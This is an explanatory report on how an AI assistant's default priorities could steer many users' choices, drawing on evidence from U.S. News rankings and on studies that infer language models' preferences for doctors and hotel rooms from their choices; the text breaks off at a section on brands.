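# What happens when one AI model's default priorities shape millions of choices

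## How a default weighting turns into a choice

People use AI assistants, which are general-purpose AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, to advise them or to choose for them. Many of these choices are between options that differ in several ways at once, such as a college that leads to higher pay and one that costs less, or a more secure job and one closer to home. A recommendation between them depends on a weighting, meaning how much each attribute counts relative to the others. When the user hasn't said what matters, the answer still reflects some weighting, which is the assistant's default. School counsellors have defaults too, but each advises perhaps a few hundred students, while a popular model's default reaches millions of people. It could change what they choose, what colleges and companies compete on, and eventually what people regard as important.

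OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026. How much of that use is advice depends on the definition. OpenAI sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing, and defines asking as seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions (OpenAI 2026). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarises a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations, puts asking at 49% of messages. That category includes plain factual questions, so it is far too broad a measure of advice on choices. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a much narrower measure, counting only conversations where people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 6% of the Claude conversations in the sample qualified. Of those, 26% concerned careers and 11% personal finance, so career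 guidance made up roughly 1.6% of all conversations. Even a small share amounts to many questions at ChatGPT's scale. If one in a hundred of its weekly users asked about a single job, course or purchase, that would make ten million such questions a week.

### The weighting inside a recommendation

The simplest way to write a weighting down is as a weighted score:

score = (weight 1 × value 1) + (weight 2 × value 2) + … + (weight n × value n)

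Each value is a score for how well the option does on one attribute, here from 0 to 1. Each weight is the attribute's share of the overall judgement, so the weights add up to 1. The example compares two colleges on three attributes.

| | Earnings | Affordability | Closeness to home | Score with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Score with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
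| College B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

College A's first score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.73. Only the weights differ between the last two columns, and that difference reverses the recommendation. If the weight not given to earnings is split evenly between affordability and closeness, college A wins when the weight on earnings is above 0.625, and college B wins when it is below.

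Anyone could estimate how a language model weights the attributes of colleges by asking it to choose between hundreds of pairs, changing one attribute at a time, and finding the weights that best reproduce its answers. This works even if nobody wrote the weights down and the model never computes a weighted sum. In that sense, the advice "go to A, its graduates earn more" contains a weighting even though it mentions only one attribute.

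The formula is an approximation. If a student cannot pay more than a certain fee, no salary makes up for a fee above that limit. Attributes also interact. Living near home, for example, matters more to someone who would save rent by staying with their parents. A more complicated rule can handle both cases, but it must still specify how much of one good thing is worth giving up for another.

### One answer for a thousand students

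Suppose 1,000 students are choosing between these two colleges. On their own, 400 would use the first weighting and pick A, and 600 would use the second and pick B. None of them tells the assistant their priorities, so it applies the first weighting and recommends A to everyone. If they all follow its advice, A gets 1,000 students and B gets none. The 600 who would have picked B end up at a college that scores 0.54 on their own weighting instead of one that scores 0.72.

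The recommendation can reverse the majority even if most students choose for themselves. If a fraction f of the students, spread evenly across both groups, follow the recommendation regardless of their own preference, College A's share is 0.4 + 0.6f, which exceeds one half once f exceeds one sixth. About 170 such students in 1,000 are enough to turn a majority for B into a majority for A.

### Why silence leaves the assistant with a default

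An assistant aiming for a neutral answer might give every attribute the same weight. With a third each, college A scores 0.50 and college B 0.73, so equal weighting favors B. The result also depends on how the attributes are divided. If earnings were split into four measures of pay, with A scoring 0.9 and B 0.6 on each, equal weights across all six attributes would put A ahead, 0.70 to 0.67.

When a model offers a list instead of a single winner, its defaults still affect what gets on the list and in what order. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants as "emergent choice architects". Choice architecture is the way a setting presents options, such as which products a shop puts at eye level. A manager decides that in a shop, but a language model composes its short list when asked, without anyone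 having selected the brands. A shopper may never consider a brand that the list leaves out. In the paper's tests of six commercial models, adding a shopper's goals and constraints to the request changed which brands came back. When a request names only a product category, the model is left to fill in the goals and constraints.

The assistant can also ask the user what matters before answering, which is probably the best way round the problem, but this does not remove the default entirely. The assistant still chooses which attributes to mention in its question, and a user who replies "I don't know, you tell me" leaves the weighting to the assistant. Other users may settle only part of it. A student who answers "somewhere affordable" has said that cost matters, but not how much future salary they would trade for lower fees.

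How often users leave their priorities unstated is an open question, and none of the usage figures above separates those who state them from those who don't. OpenAI describes people explaining what matters to them and what constraints they face, which would give a default less influence. But in the same passage it describes ChatGPT helping them to "establish criteria", and a person who needs that help is asking the model for a weighting.

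A default is different from an error or a bias. An error is a factual mistake that somebody could check against the records, such as overstating what college A's graduates earn. A bias is a systematic tilt away from a standard the advice ought to meet, such as steering women towards the cheaper college and men with identical grades and finances towards the more expensive one. The weighting of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 violates no such standard, and it is exactly right for 400 of the students. But an assistant that uses it can get every fact right, treat everyone identically, and still give 600 students advice that does not suit them.

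Some defaults are nonetheless better than others. Recommending B to all 1,000 students would leave 400 of them with the wrong college, and each would lose only 0.07 on their own scale, against 0.18 for each of the 600 whom the first default misdirects. (Comparing the losses assumes that a point on one student's scale is worth a point on another's, which is debatable. The head count favours B either way.)

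### What entrenchment would require

A weighting is entrenched when it persists because of its own past influence, even where people's independent preferences would not support it. An assistant's default becomes entrenched only if five things happen in order: the model has a stable weighting, people follow it, their choices become more alike, the institutions they choose among respond to this change, and later models learn from the result.

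Stability means that the model leans the same way across repeated questions, different wordings and different users, even if its answers sometimes vary. Malthouse and colleagues point out that repeated requests can produce different brands in a different order, so they treat a recommendation as a probability. This randomness weakens a default without cancelling it. If an assistant recommended college A in 80% of conversations and all 1,000 students complied, 800 would still go there instead of 400. The 20% who were recommended college B would be picked at random, not because it suits them. A default would no longer shift choices this way if rival models leaned in different directions, or if assistants already knew enough about each user to have little need for a default.

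Following the advice only matters if the person would otherwise have done something else, which usage data cannot show. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals, but it could not tell from transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. When people delegate the choice to the assistant, they lose the chance to disagree before it is made.

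Whether choices become more alike depends on what the assistant replaces. A single default narrows the range if students used to take advice from parents, teachers and older friends with different priorities, but it may not if they all used to consult the same published ranking. An early experiment suggests that it also matters a good deal whether the assistant has any information about the person. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had an AI agent choose films, books and podcasts for 348 people. When the agent had no information about the person, it picked markedly more popular items than people picked for themselves. When it had a short summary of the person, its picks were less mainstream than the person's own.

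The next step happens only if institutions notice the shift, gain by responding to it and know how to respond. College B, for example, might react to losing students by cutting bursaries to pay for a careers office. Law schools and universities have faced this kind of pressure from published rankings, which disclose their weights. An assistant's default is harder to respond to. Malthouse and colleagues list the levers available to brands in each setting, from packaging and shelf fees in shops to paid bids in search engines. They describe the levers for language models as largely unknown, apart from a brand's presence and framing in the training text. A college that cannot see the weighting may respond late or to the wrong thing.

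The last link closes a feedback loop, in which recommendations change the world and those changes shape later recommendations. If more students attend college A, more reviews, news stories and alumni profiles will be written about it, and some of that text could end up in the next model's training data. The loop continues only if the new text changes the next model's weighting and the developer leaves that change in place. Developers can retrain a model to behave differently, so a company that noticed the loop could break it deliberately.

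Even a complete loop would not prove entrenchment. Students might keep favouring earnings because rents have risen, in which case the weighting would persist for a good reason. Establishing entrenchment requires knowing what people would prefer without the assistant's past influence, which gets harder to observe the longer that influence lasts. After ten years of the same advice, a survey might find that 700 in 1,000 students put earnings first, but there would be no straightforward way to tell how many did so because of the advice.

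### Four kinds of harm

Even without the rest of the chain, a stable default that people follow leaves some of them with options that suit them less, as with the 600 students at the wrong college. This is also the easiest harm for an individual to avoid, because a student who tells the assistant that cost and distance matter can get a different answer.

Crowding is harder to escape, because a student who states her priorities perfectly can still lose her place to someone who never stated any. Suppose 1,000 students apply to college A, which has 400 places and fills them by lottery. If the college suits 400 of those applicants, on average only 160 of them will get in. All 400 would have had places if everyone had applied according to their own priorities.

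A shared weighting excludes whatever scores badly under it. If one adviser in twenty undervalues college B, B loses few students because the other nineteen still send them there. If all the advice comes from one default that undervalues B, there are no other advisers to make up the loss. The same can happen to people when the shared weighting judges applicants. Researchers call it systemic rejection when every decision-maker turns down the same applicant.

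Society can also lose variety in what it values. This is the most speculative of the harms, and it depends on the later links in the chain. Cheap colleges close to home might close or become more like A, and students who would have wanted one would no longer have that option. This could happen without anyone feeling badly advised, because a generation that had only ever compared colleges on graduate pay might be content with the result.

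### Advising people who choose, judging people who apply

Much of the relevant research is about algorithms that judge applicants, rather than assistants that advise people who are choosing, as in the college example. An employer's software might score job candidates, or a lender's might score borrowers. The same formula applies, but it scores applicants instead of colleges, using attributes such as years of experience or gaps in employment instead of earnings and cost. When many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, the result is called algorithmic monoculture.

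Someone who gets advice from a model can argue with it, add information or ignore it. A job applicant screened by a model usually cannot see the weighting, let alone change it, and the employer who could change it may have bought the software ready-made. Too many people pursue the same places when they all get the same advice, whereas shared screening software shuts the same people out of many places at once. Findings about hiring software therefore do not automatically apply to shopping or college advice, where the user can reject a recommendation. Users lose some of that control as they delegate more to the assistant. A student can also encounter both advice and screening in one year, if an assistant recommends a college and that college's software then scores the application.

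## What published rankings did to applicants and institutions

U.S. News & World Report has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. Its list is the closest thing on record to a default weighting used by large numbers of people. The publisher decides how much each attribute of a school counts, and applicants see the resulting ranking whatever they care about. The parallel with an AI assistant is loose, because the weights are public and every reader gets the same list. But researchers have had three decades to measure how applicants and schools responded, far longer than they have had with assistants.

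### How fixed weights make one list

In the years that researchers have studied most closely, U.S. News ranked law schools on four groups of measures. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) gives the weights as 40% for reputation among academics and legal professionals, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' success in finding jobs and 15% for faculty resources. The magazine adds up each school's weighted points and rescales them so that the top school gets 100. If Yale is top with 22 points and the University of Alabama has 10.4, Alabama's score is 100 × 10.4/22, or 47.3. From 1993 to 2003, the magazine gave the top 50 schools a numbered rank and divided the other 130 or so into three equal tiers, each listed alphabetically.

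The ranking gives each school a weighted score, as in the two-college example, and then sorts the schools by score. The ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. When Sauder and Lancaster reconstructed the scores for 2000 to 2003, they found roughly a bell curve, with a few schools far ahead and many bunched in the middle, where a trivial change in score can move a school several places. About 68% of the schools with a numbered rank changed rank in a typical year, which is a lot for institutions that change slowly.

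A ranking's stated weights can also be a poor guide to what decides the order. *Reacting to Rankings* (Pope, 2008) gives an example from the U.S. News list of hospitals. The magazine described a hospital's score as one third reputation among physicians, one third death rates and one third other measures such as nursing levels. In the 2000 list, however, reputation alone explained about 95% of the variation in the final scores, and death rates explained less than 1%. The magazine had not put the measures on a common scale. Death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, varied much less between hospitals than reputation did, so they had little effect on the order despite their equal official weight.

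Something similar may be true of law schools. In a 1998 study for the law schools' own association, Klein and Hamilton found that the median Law School Admission Test (LSAT) score of a school's new students explained 90% of the differences in rank. Sauder and Lancaster go too far in taking this to mean that the other measures had little effect. Schools with strong reputations also attract students with high scores, so the median LSAT score partly reflects reputation.

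No fact about law schools determines the weights a ranking should use. Jeffrey Stake, a law professor, built a website where students could set their own weights, and small changes noticeably reordered the schools. Applicants could use the site to get a personal ranking if they knew about it and had some idea what weights to enter.

Law schools became the best-studied case because they found it so hard to avoid being ranked. Magazines ranked only the top 25 or 50 institutions in most other fields, but a single publication dominated in law, and it ranked every accredited school on one scale. A school that disliked the weights could not point to an equally famous list on which it did better.

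### What a place was worth to a law school

Sauder and Lancaster compared each law school with itself in other years, because better schools tend to have both higher ranks and more applicants, so a simple correlation between rank and applications would prove very little. This method, called fixed effects, removes the influence of anything about a school that stays the same, such as its location or long-standing fame. They used official admissions data from the 1996 to 2003 editions of the law schools' guide, matched each year's applications to the ranking that applicants would have seen, and adjusted for school size and nationwide changes in applications.

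Among the top 50, moving up one place brought a school nearly 19 more applications. The share of its applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or above rose by 0.13 percentage points, the share of admitted students who enrolled rose by 0.18 points, and the acceptance rate fell by 0.2 points. Being in the top tier rather than the fourth brought a school about 177 more applications, but application numbers did not differ reliably among the three lower tiers.

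These effects are small for a single place but add up over a large fall. The University of Wisconsin dropped from 23rd in the 1996 list to 43rd in 1997, and its applications then fell from 1,915 to 1,536. Top-tier schools lost 9% on average over the same period, so Wisconsin would probably have lost about 170 of those 379 applications anyway. The remaining 200 or so work out to roughly ten per place, about half of what the general estimate predicts. The number of its applicants with LSAT scores above 160 fell from 614 to 444.

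Comparing a school with itself over time cannot rule out real changes in quality. If a school hired several famous professors, its rank and its applications might both rise even if no applicant saw the ranking. Sauder and Lancaster argue that most year-to-year movement in rank is statistical noise. This is plausible because the schools are so tightly bunched, but they do not test it directly. Researchers studying hospitals and undergraduate colleges have found better ways to separate the effect of rank from the effect of quality.

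### Separating rank from quality

Hospitals are a demanding test of whether rankings affect choices, since distance, insurance and doctors' referrals limit where a patient can go. Pope counted patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, in ranked hospital specialties such as cardiology. The records covered California from 1998 to 2004 and a sample of hospitals elsewhere from 1994 to 2002. When a specialty moved up one place, it treated 0.88% more non-emergency patients. The average specialty treated 120 such patients in half a year, so moving up one place meant about one extra patient in that time. But ranks moved by 5.5 places a year on average, enough to change the number of these patients by about 5%.

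The study's strength is its three checks. One used emergency patients, who have little time to consult a magazine, and their numbers did not change with a hospital's rank. If something else, such as a growing local population, had been driving the result, emergency cases should have risen as well.

Pope then tested whether patients were reacting to the underlying improvements rather than to the published rank. The data behind each list were one to three years old when the magazine published it, so patients reacting to the improvements would have started arriving before the new rank came out. The effect on patient numbers appeared mainly after publication. The estimate for the following year's rank was less than half as large as the estimate for the current rank, and it was not statistically significant.

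The last check used the fact that U.S. News prints a score beside each rank. In 1998 the score for digestive disorders at the University of California's San Francisco hospital fell, and the hospital slipped from 6th to 8th, behind its Los Angeles counterpart. Between 2002 and 2003 the gap between the two hospitals' scores changed by the same amount, but neither changed rank. Patients who cared about the score should have responded equally to both events. Across the whole sample, the effect of rank stayed about the same size after Pope controlled for the score, so people were reacting to the order, even though the more informative number was printed next to it. (They may have been referring doctors as well as patients, because the data can't tell the two apart.)

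Official quality data do not always have this effect. New York State has published hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery since 1991. Pope cites one study in which hospitals flagged as unusually poor lost patients but those flagged as unusually good gained none, and another that found no change in market share. A magazine ranking based almost entirely on reputation may therefore have influenced where patients went more than the state's death rates did.

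The cleanest test of how rankings affect applications to undergraduate colleges uses changes in the U.S. News formula, which can move a college up or down even when the college itself hasn't changed. Meyer, Hanson and Hickman (2017) report in *Perceptions of Institutional Quality* that Luca and Smith used such changes in 2013 and found that a one-place improvement raised applications by 1% to 2%. Luca and Smith also found that rank had no effect on applications when the magazine listed colleges alphabetically. Readers could still have looked up each college's rank, but few seem to have done so.

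Meyer and colleagues found a similar effect of layout in data on ranked national universities and liberal arts colleges from 2004 to 2013. In the printed guide, the first page of each list ended at or just before rank 50. Colleges just past that point received 2% to 6% fewer applications than those just before it, although their quality scores showed no corresponding drop. The gap was larger in the earlier years, when more people used the printed guide. They found no such gap at other ranks that were neither page ends nor round numbers. Because a page break contains no information about a college, this is strong, though not conclusive, observational evidence that the display itself changed where people applied.

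Bowman and Bastedo (2009), in *Getting on the Front Page*, had already studied movement onto that first page between 1997 and 2004. Liberal arts colleges that reached it received 9.6% more applications the next year, and their acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. They also compared each college with itself, and controlled for tuition, teaching budgets and the make-up of the student body. But only 15 liberal arts colleges and nine universities moved onto or off the page, and U.S. News did not publish scores for colleges below it at the time. Meyer and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to rule out a real difference in quality.

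Bowman and Bastedo add that rank mattered more for some institutions than for others. Among the top 25 national universities, each place gained brought 1.5% more applications. Among universities ranked 26th to 50th, individual places had no detectable effect on any admissions measure. At liberal arts colleges ranked 26th to 50th, new students' SAT scores were about 13 points higher after a $1,000 rise in tuition. Applicants evidently used other cues besides rankings, and some seemed to treat a high price as a sign of prestige.

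Moving up one place in the rankings therefore raised demand by roughly 1% at law schools, hospitals and colleges. This fits what students report. In a 2009 survey that Meyer and colleagues cite, 18.5% of new students called magazine rankings "very important" to their choice. *'U.S. News' Rankings Not the 'Behemoth' Perceived* reports a consultancy's survey in which students rated rankings below academic substance, affordability and safety. Most people do not follow the rankings, but the rankings push everyone who notices them in the same direction, while people's other reasons vary and partly cancel out.

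When a college rises in the rankings, some of its gain in applications comes at the expense of similar colleges, even if they have changed nothing. Reback and Alter found that a college's applications fell by 6.3% after a similar college climbed into ranks 11 to 25 of the U.S. News list, according to the American Educational Research Association's summary, *University Rankings Influence Number and Competitiveness of Applicants* (2014).

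### What law schools did about it

The fullest account of how institutions reacted is *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. It draws on interviews with deans, admissions officers, careers staff and professors. Sauder and Lancaster also quote from an earlier stage of the project, which consisted of 135 interviews with people from more than 50 law schools. Reactivity is the tendency of people and institutions to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them, and Espeland and Sauder trace it to two mechanisms.

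One effect of rankings is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Suppose two law schools are equally good, but chance puts one five places lower. Some strong applicants choose the other school, so the lower-ranked school's median LSAT score falls, and the following year it merits the lower rank by the magazine's standards. The same can happen if a university funds its law school according to its rank. Espeland and Sauder add that past ranks may influence responses to the reputation survey, and that schools gradually change to fit the ranking formula.

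Administrators certainly believed in this spiral. One whose school had dropped to the third tier called it "a vicious cycle", in which students and employers both cited the tier as a reason to stay away. Sauder and Lancaster found some statistical support. Each additional percentage point of applicants with LSAT scores above 160 went with a later improvement of half a place. Put together with their other estimates, though, the loop looks weak. A school that rose ten places would gain 1.3 percentage points of such applicants, and those would lift it by about two thirds of a place. On these figures the applicant pool passes on only about a fifteenth of the original change, so the process fades quickly instead of feeding on itself. The best predictor of a school's rank was simply its rank the year before, which could reflect lasting quality as easily as past influence. (The calculation leaves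 out whatever donors, employers and universities do in response.)

Espeland and Sauder's other mechanism is commensuration, turning different qualities into one number. An evening programme for working adults and an elite school that trains future judges do different jobs, but scoring them on the same scale makes them look like worse and better versions of the same thing. The score is also easy to pass on to people who know nothing else about either school, such as a trustee or an employer in another state. It relies on relative weights that nobody would defend on their own. In the 2003 formula, the number of library volumes counted for 0.75% of a school's score and reputation for 40%.

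According to Sauder and Lancaster, the deans reported spending far more on marketing, including glossy brochures for the people who filled in the magazine's survey. They said that admissions offices gave more weight to LSAT scores, and that careers offices shifted from counselling students towards maximising employment figures. Administrators also said that changes in rank affected their job security, which would give them a personal reason to watch the rankings.

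Scholarships show most clearly how a ranking's weights can change who benefits. Law schools moved money from students who needed it to students with high scores. For example, a school with one scholarship left might have to choose between an applicant who scored 166 on the LSAT and could afford the fees, and one who scored 154 and could not. Only the first would help raise the school's median score. The formula allowed schools to help poorer students but gave them no credit for it, and they could earn credit by spending the same money on high scorers.

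Ranking pressure was greatest on law schools with unusual missions, such as training lawyers for public service or opening the profession to working-class and minority students. Staff at these schools told Espeland and Sauder that the ranking gave them no credit for their mission and often penalised them for it, because applicants they wanted to admit had lower test scores. The schools could keep to the mission and accept a worse rank, or raise their scores and admit fewer of the students they were meant to serve. This pressure could reduce the variety in what institutions offer, which is the most speculative harm in the chain. The interviews show that schools faced the pressure but do not establish how many gave way.

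Rankings also affected public funding. *Ranking Affects the Financial Resources of Public Colleges*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of Jin and Whalley's study of state funding, reports that public colleges' funding increased in response to U.S. News coverage. It is less clear whether students benefited, since the study did not test the effect on how many students graduated.

### Why the schools could not ignore it

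Organisations often comply with outside demands only on paper. A company might adopt a policy and appoint someone to oversee it, but change nothing else. Sociologists call this decoupling, and it would have been a sensible way for law schools to respond to rankings that most of their deans thought unsound. In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland ask why it failed.

Part of the researchers' explanation is that the ranking worked like constant surveillance. It came out every year, covered every school, and could be checked by any applicant or trustee, so no school could shield itself through internal policy. Rank is also relative, so a school that stood still would fall if its rivals improved. One dean told the researchers that faculty and administrators called the rankings nonsense until their school dropped and the trustees asked why they should give it more money.

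Sauder and Espeland also describe the effect on staff, drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that people under observation learn to police themselves. Administrators became anxious about the next ranking and began to judge their own work by it. Some enjoyed working out how to move up. Even those who fought the rankings had to study them closely, which kept the numbers at the centre of discussion. Over time, staff came to see the measures as a normal description of a good law school, including some who would have rejected that description if asked directly.

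An assistant doesn't publish an annual table, so trustees could hardly confront a dean about a fall that nobody can see. Unless someone measures and publishes what assistants recommend, institutions would feel pressure only through lost applicants. The evidence from rankings suggests a loss of about 1% of applicants for each place an institution falls.

### How much the rankings caused

Interviews are good evidence that administrators felt pressure and believed they were responding to it, but weaker evidence about how law schools would have developed without the U.S. News rankings. Applications to law schools fell dramatically between 1996 and 2000, and schools competing for fewer students might well have bought more advertising and offered strong candidates more discounts anyway. A dean who has cut aid for poorer students also has a motive to blame the rankings.

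Some of the changes, however, are hard to explain except as responses to the ranking formula. A school trying only to attract students has no need to send brochures to the people who complete a reputation survey. It would also gain little by briefly hiring its own unemployed graduates around the time the magazine counted jobs, as one president of the law schools' association said some schools did. The case is weaker for broad trends, such as more marketing and more merit scholarships, which were already happening and which rankings probably sped up.

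Tuition was an exception to the influence of rankings. Sauder and Lancaster found that tuition barely tracked changes in a school's rank over time, even though higher-ranked schools might be expected to charge more. The only reliable difference was that third-tier schools charged about $200 less than fourth-tier ones, which nobody had predicted.

Business schools are a rough comparison for law schools, because several well-known publications rank business schools by different methods. *Strength in Numbers?* (Sauder and Espeland, 2006) argues that rankings therefore constrain business schools less. The lists disagree, so a school can advertise the one that suits it, and a fall on any single list does less damage. The two kinds of school differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled test, but it fits the idea that an entrenched weighting depends on having no serious rival.

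### The case for rankings

Before 1990, an applicant who wanted to compare law schools relied on personal contacts, a college adviser or one of a few guidebooks. This presumably favored people with lawyers in the family. U.S. News argued in an early issue that it was easier to learn about the relative merits of compact disc players than of professional schools, and that some educators liked it that way. A cheap public list gave applicants without such contacts at least a starting point.

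Published rankings also made it harder for schools to exaggerate their merits. One of the few deans who supported the rankings told the interviewers that with numbers in circulation "it's harder to pull the wool over people's eyes". The dean compared them to consumer reports on cars, saying that people may quarrel with the formula but are better off with the information. Many critics in law schools accepted that the rankings had brought some transparency but thought they did more harm than good.

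In 1998 the law professor Russell Korobkin argued, according to Sauder and Lancaster's summary, that the accuracy of a ranking hardly matters. He held that a ranking is useful because it gives the best students and the best employers a shared idea of where to find each other. This argument has some force for a student who wants to join a top law firm, but less for someone choosing a school close to home, who gains nothing from knowing where those firms recruit. It also gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to another, so if it is right, society might as well choose a ranking that rewards good teaching or low debt.

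The evidence on layout also weakens the argument from information, because a well-informed applicant would not care where a page ended. The applicants Meyer and colleagues studied could see a quality score for every ranked college, but enough of them overlooked it to produce a measurable gap at the page break.

### The boycott and the new weights

Law schools complained about the U.S. News rankings for years with little effect. From 1997, most deans signed an annual letter of protest that went to everyone registering for the LSAT. Of the 186 deans, 178 signed it in 2003. U.S. News kept publishing the rankings, and the schools kept supplying it with data.

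In November 2022, Yale Law School, which had come first in every annual list, announced that it would stop cooperating with the rankings. Its dean, Heather Gerken, argued that the formula discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and giving need-based aid, much as Espeland and Sauder's interviewees had said 15 years earlier. Harvard's law school withdrew the same day, and more than 40 others followed within a few months. Harvard Medical School left the separate medical ranking in January 2023, and other medical schools followed, including Stanford's and Columbia's.

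U.S. News kept ranking law schools regardless. It could rank a school without the school's help because accredited schools have to publish a lot of data for the American Bar Association. But it dropped the measures that depended on schools' cooperation and changed the weights substantially.

| Part of the law school score | Weight in 2022 | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
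| Test scores, grades and acceptance rate | 21% | 10% |
| Graduates' employment | 18% | 33% |
| Passing the bar exam | 3% | 25% |
| School spending and graduates' debt | 15% | 0% |
| Staffing and library | 3% | 7% |

The magazine also began to give full credit for graduates in public-interest fellowships funded by their own school, which addressed one of Yale's main complaints. A publisher can change an established weighting quickly once it decides to. The weight on reputation and admissions fell from 61% to 35% in a single year, after staying fairly stable for three decades.

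The top of the rankings changed much less than the formula did. Yale and Stanford shared first place in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Schools lower down moved more, partly because employment and exam results vary from year to year. In 2024, U.S. News began averaging those results over two years to make the rankings more stable. Schools that do well on one measure of prestige tend to do well on the others, so even a large change in the weights may leave the top schools in the same positions.

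The new formula also didn't suit every school that had suffered under the old one. A graduate who takes a job in public service now helps a school's rank as much as one who joins a rich law firm, because salary doesn't count. But a school that admits students with weaker academic records still faces a risk. It loses fewer points for their entry test scores, but if more of those students fail the bar exam, it loses points on a measure that counts for eight times as much as before.

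The medical schools' withdrawal did more damage to the list, because less of the data U.S. News needed was public. In 2024 U.S. News stopped numbering medical schools and sorted them into four broad tiers. It left out schools that had not supplied data, so several of the most famous, including Harvard, no longer had a rank.

In both cases the pressure came from institutions that could leave with little risk. Applicants would have known that Yale was a good law school without the rankings, while a third-tier school that withdrew alone in 2005 would have risked losing applicants and gained nothing. The schools could also withhold their data, which worked better for the medical schools because U.S. News could not get the same figures elsewhere. A college that dislikes an assistant's default has much less to bargain with, because it has no questionnaire to leave blank and the model can still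 describe it from what other people have written.

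## What assistants favour when nobody tells them what matters

U.S. News publishes the weights behind its law school rankings, so an applicant can look up how much a school's reputation counts, but AI assistants come with no such list. Asking an assistant about its priorities isn't a reliable way to learn them, because its explanation can leave out things that affected the answer. Researchers therefore study models much as economists study shoppers, by recording their choices and inferring how much each factor counted.

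### Working backwards from choices

Once a model has chosen between enough pairs of options with randomly varied attributes, the researcher fits a choice model, which is a formula in which the probability of choosing an option rises with its weighted score. For two options, A and B, the most common version is:

probability of choosing A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance. Software then finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Unlike the weights in the college example, these don't have to add up to 1. The weight on price should be negative.

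The ratio of two weights is more informative than either weight alone because it shows how the model trades one feature against another. Suppose a sea view adds 0.6 to a hotel room's score and each extra euro subtracts 0.02. A room with the view that costs 30 euros more then scores the same as a room without it, because 30 × 0.02 is 0.6. The model acts as if the view were worth 30 euros, a figure that economists call its willingness to pay. The size of the weights shows how consistently the model follows this trade-off. If the view costs only 10 euros extra, the room with the view leads by 0.4 and the model picks it about 60% of the time. With both weights doubled, the model would still value the view at 30 euros but would pick that room 69% of the time.

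The attributes have to vary at random because good ones tend to occur together in real life. If a doctor with excellent ratings also works at a famous hospital, nobody can tell which of the two led to the recommendation. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, avoided this problem by inventing family doctors. They showed seven models sets of five doctors and asked for one recommendation from each set. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 stars raised the chance of a recommendation by 31.4 percentage points, and raising the fee from $90 to $190 lowered it by 20 points. On those figures, the better rating made up for a fee about $157 higher per visit.

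When the models chose a doctor from a list, being listed first was worth $11. A name suggesting that the doctor was a woman, or was Black, Hispanic or South Asian, was worth between $7 and $14. The models explained every choice, but at most 0.03% of the explanations mentioned gender or ethnicity. Six of the seven models were small and can be downloaded by anyone, and the seventh was GPT-4o mini, so the dollar amounts may not hold for leading assistants. Still, the result is a good reason to measure what models choose instead of relying on their explanations.

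### What three models would pay for in a hotel

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to hotel rooms in Hong Kong. The researchers took the room attributes from a 2015 study of human guests, which gave them a benchmark. The rooms differed in view, floor, minibar, cancellation terms, price (HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night), access to a club with breakfast and cocktails, and whether the guest got a smartphone to use. The researchers made 240 pairs of rooms and told each model to choose for a user who relied on it for every decision. They then swapped the order of each pair and asked again. The table shows their estimates in Hong Kong dollars, averaged over the two orders.

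| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 352 | 240 | 252 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,425 | 730 | 421 | 122 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,273 | 378 | 159 | 164 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 421 | 258 | 161 | 226 |

People valued the view about six times as much as free cancellation, while all three models valued cancellation more than the view. Reusens and colleagues stress that the human figures aren't a correct answer. A model booking for a stranger might reasonably give refunds more weight, but a traveller who wanted the view and didn't say so would often have ended up in a refundable room facing the city.

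The formula fitted Gemini's choices best (0.92, on a scale where 0 means that the attributes explain nothing), followed by GPT-4o's (0.80) and Llama's (0.63). The researchers left out four smaller models because their choices were too erratic. These models often took the first option whatever it offered, and Llama 3.2 3B always did. Some of the formulas fitted to their choices implied that a higher price made a room more attractive. The three larger models also showed some order bias, but much less.

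A short description of the user could make the larger models follow cruder rules. When the user was a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini chose on price alone, and the other two models took the cheaper room in more than 95% of pairs. This may be more reasonable than it seems, because prices in the test moved in steps of HK$400. The test can't show whether Gemini would have refused to pay HK$20 for a refundable booking. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini gave price almost no weight. The formula divides by that weight, so Gemini's estimate for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night.

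The wording of the descriptions mattered almost as much as the user did. Cutting the mention of breakfast and cocktails roughly halved the value the assistants placed on club access. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets almost doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Part of the apparent preference for clubs is therefore a response to longer descriptions.

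### Brands and apps

The hotel test gives the model two options to choose from. People often ask more open questions, such as which running shoes to buy, and the model has to come up with the names itself. To study these answers, researchers count how often each name appears.

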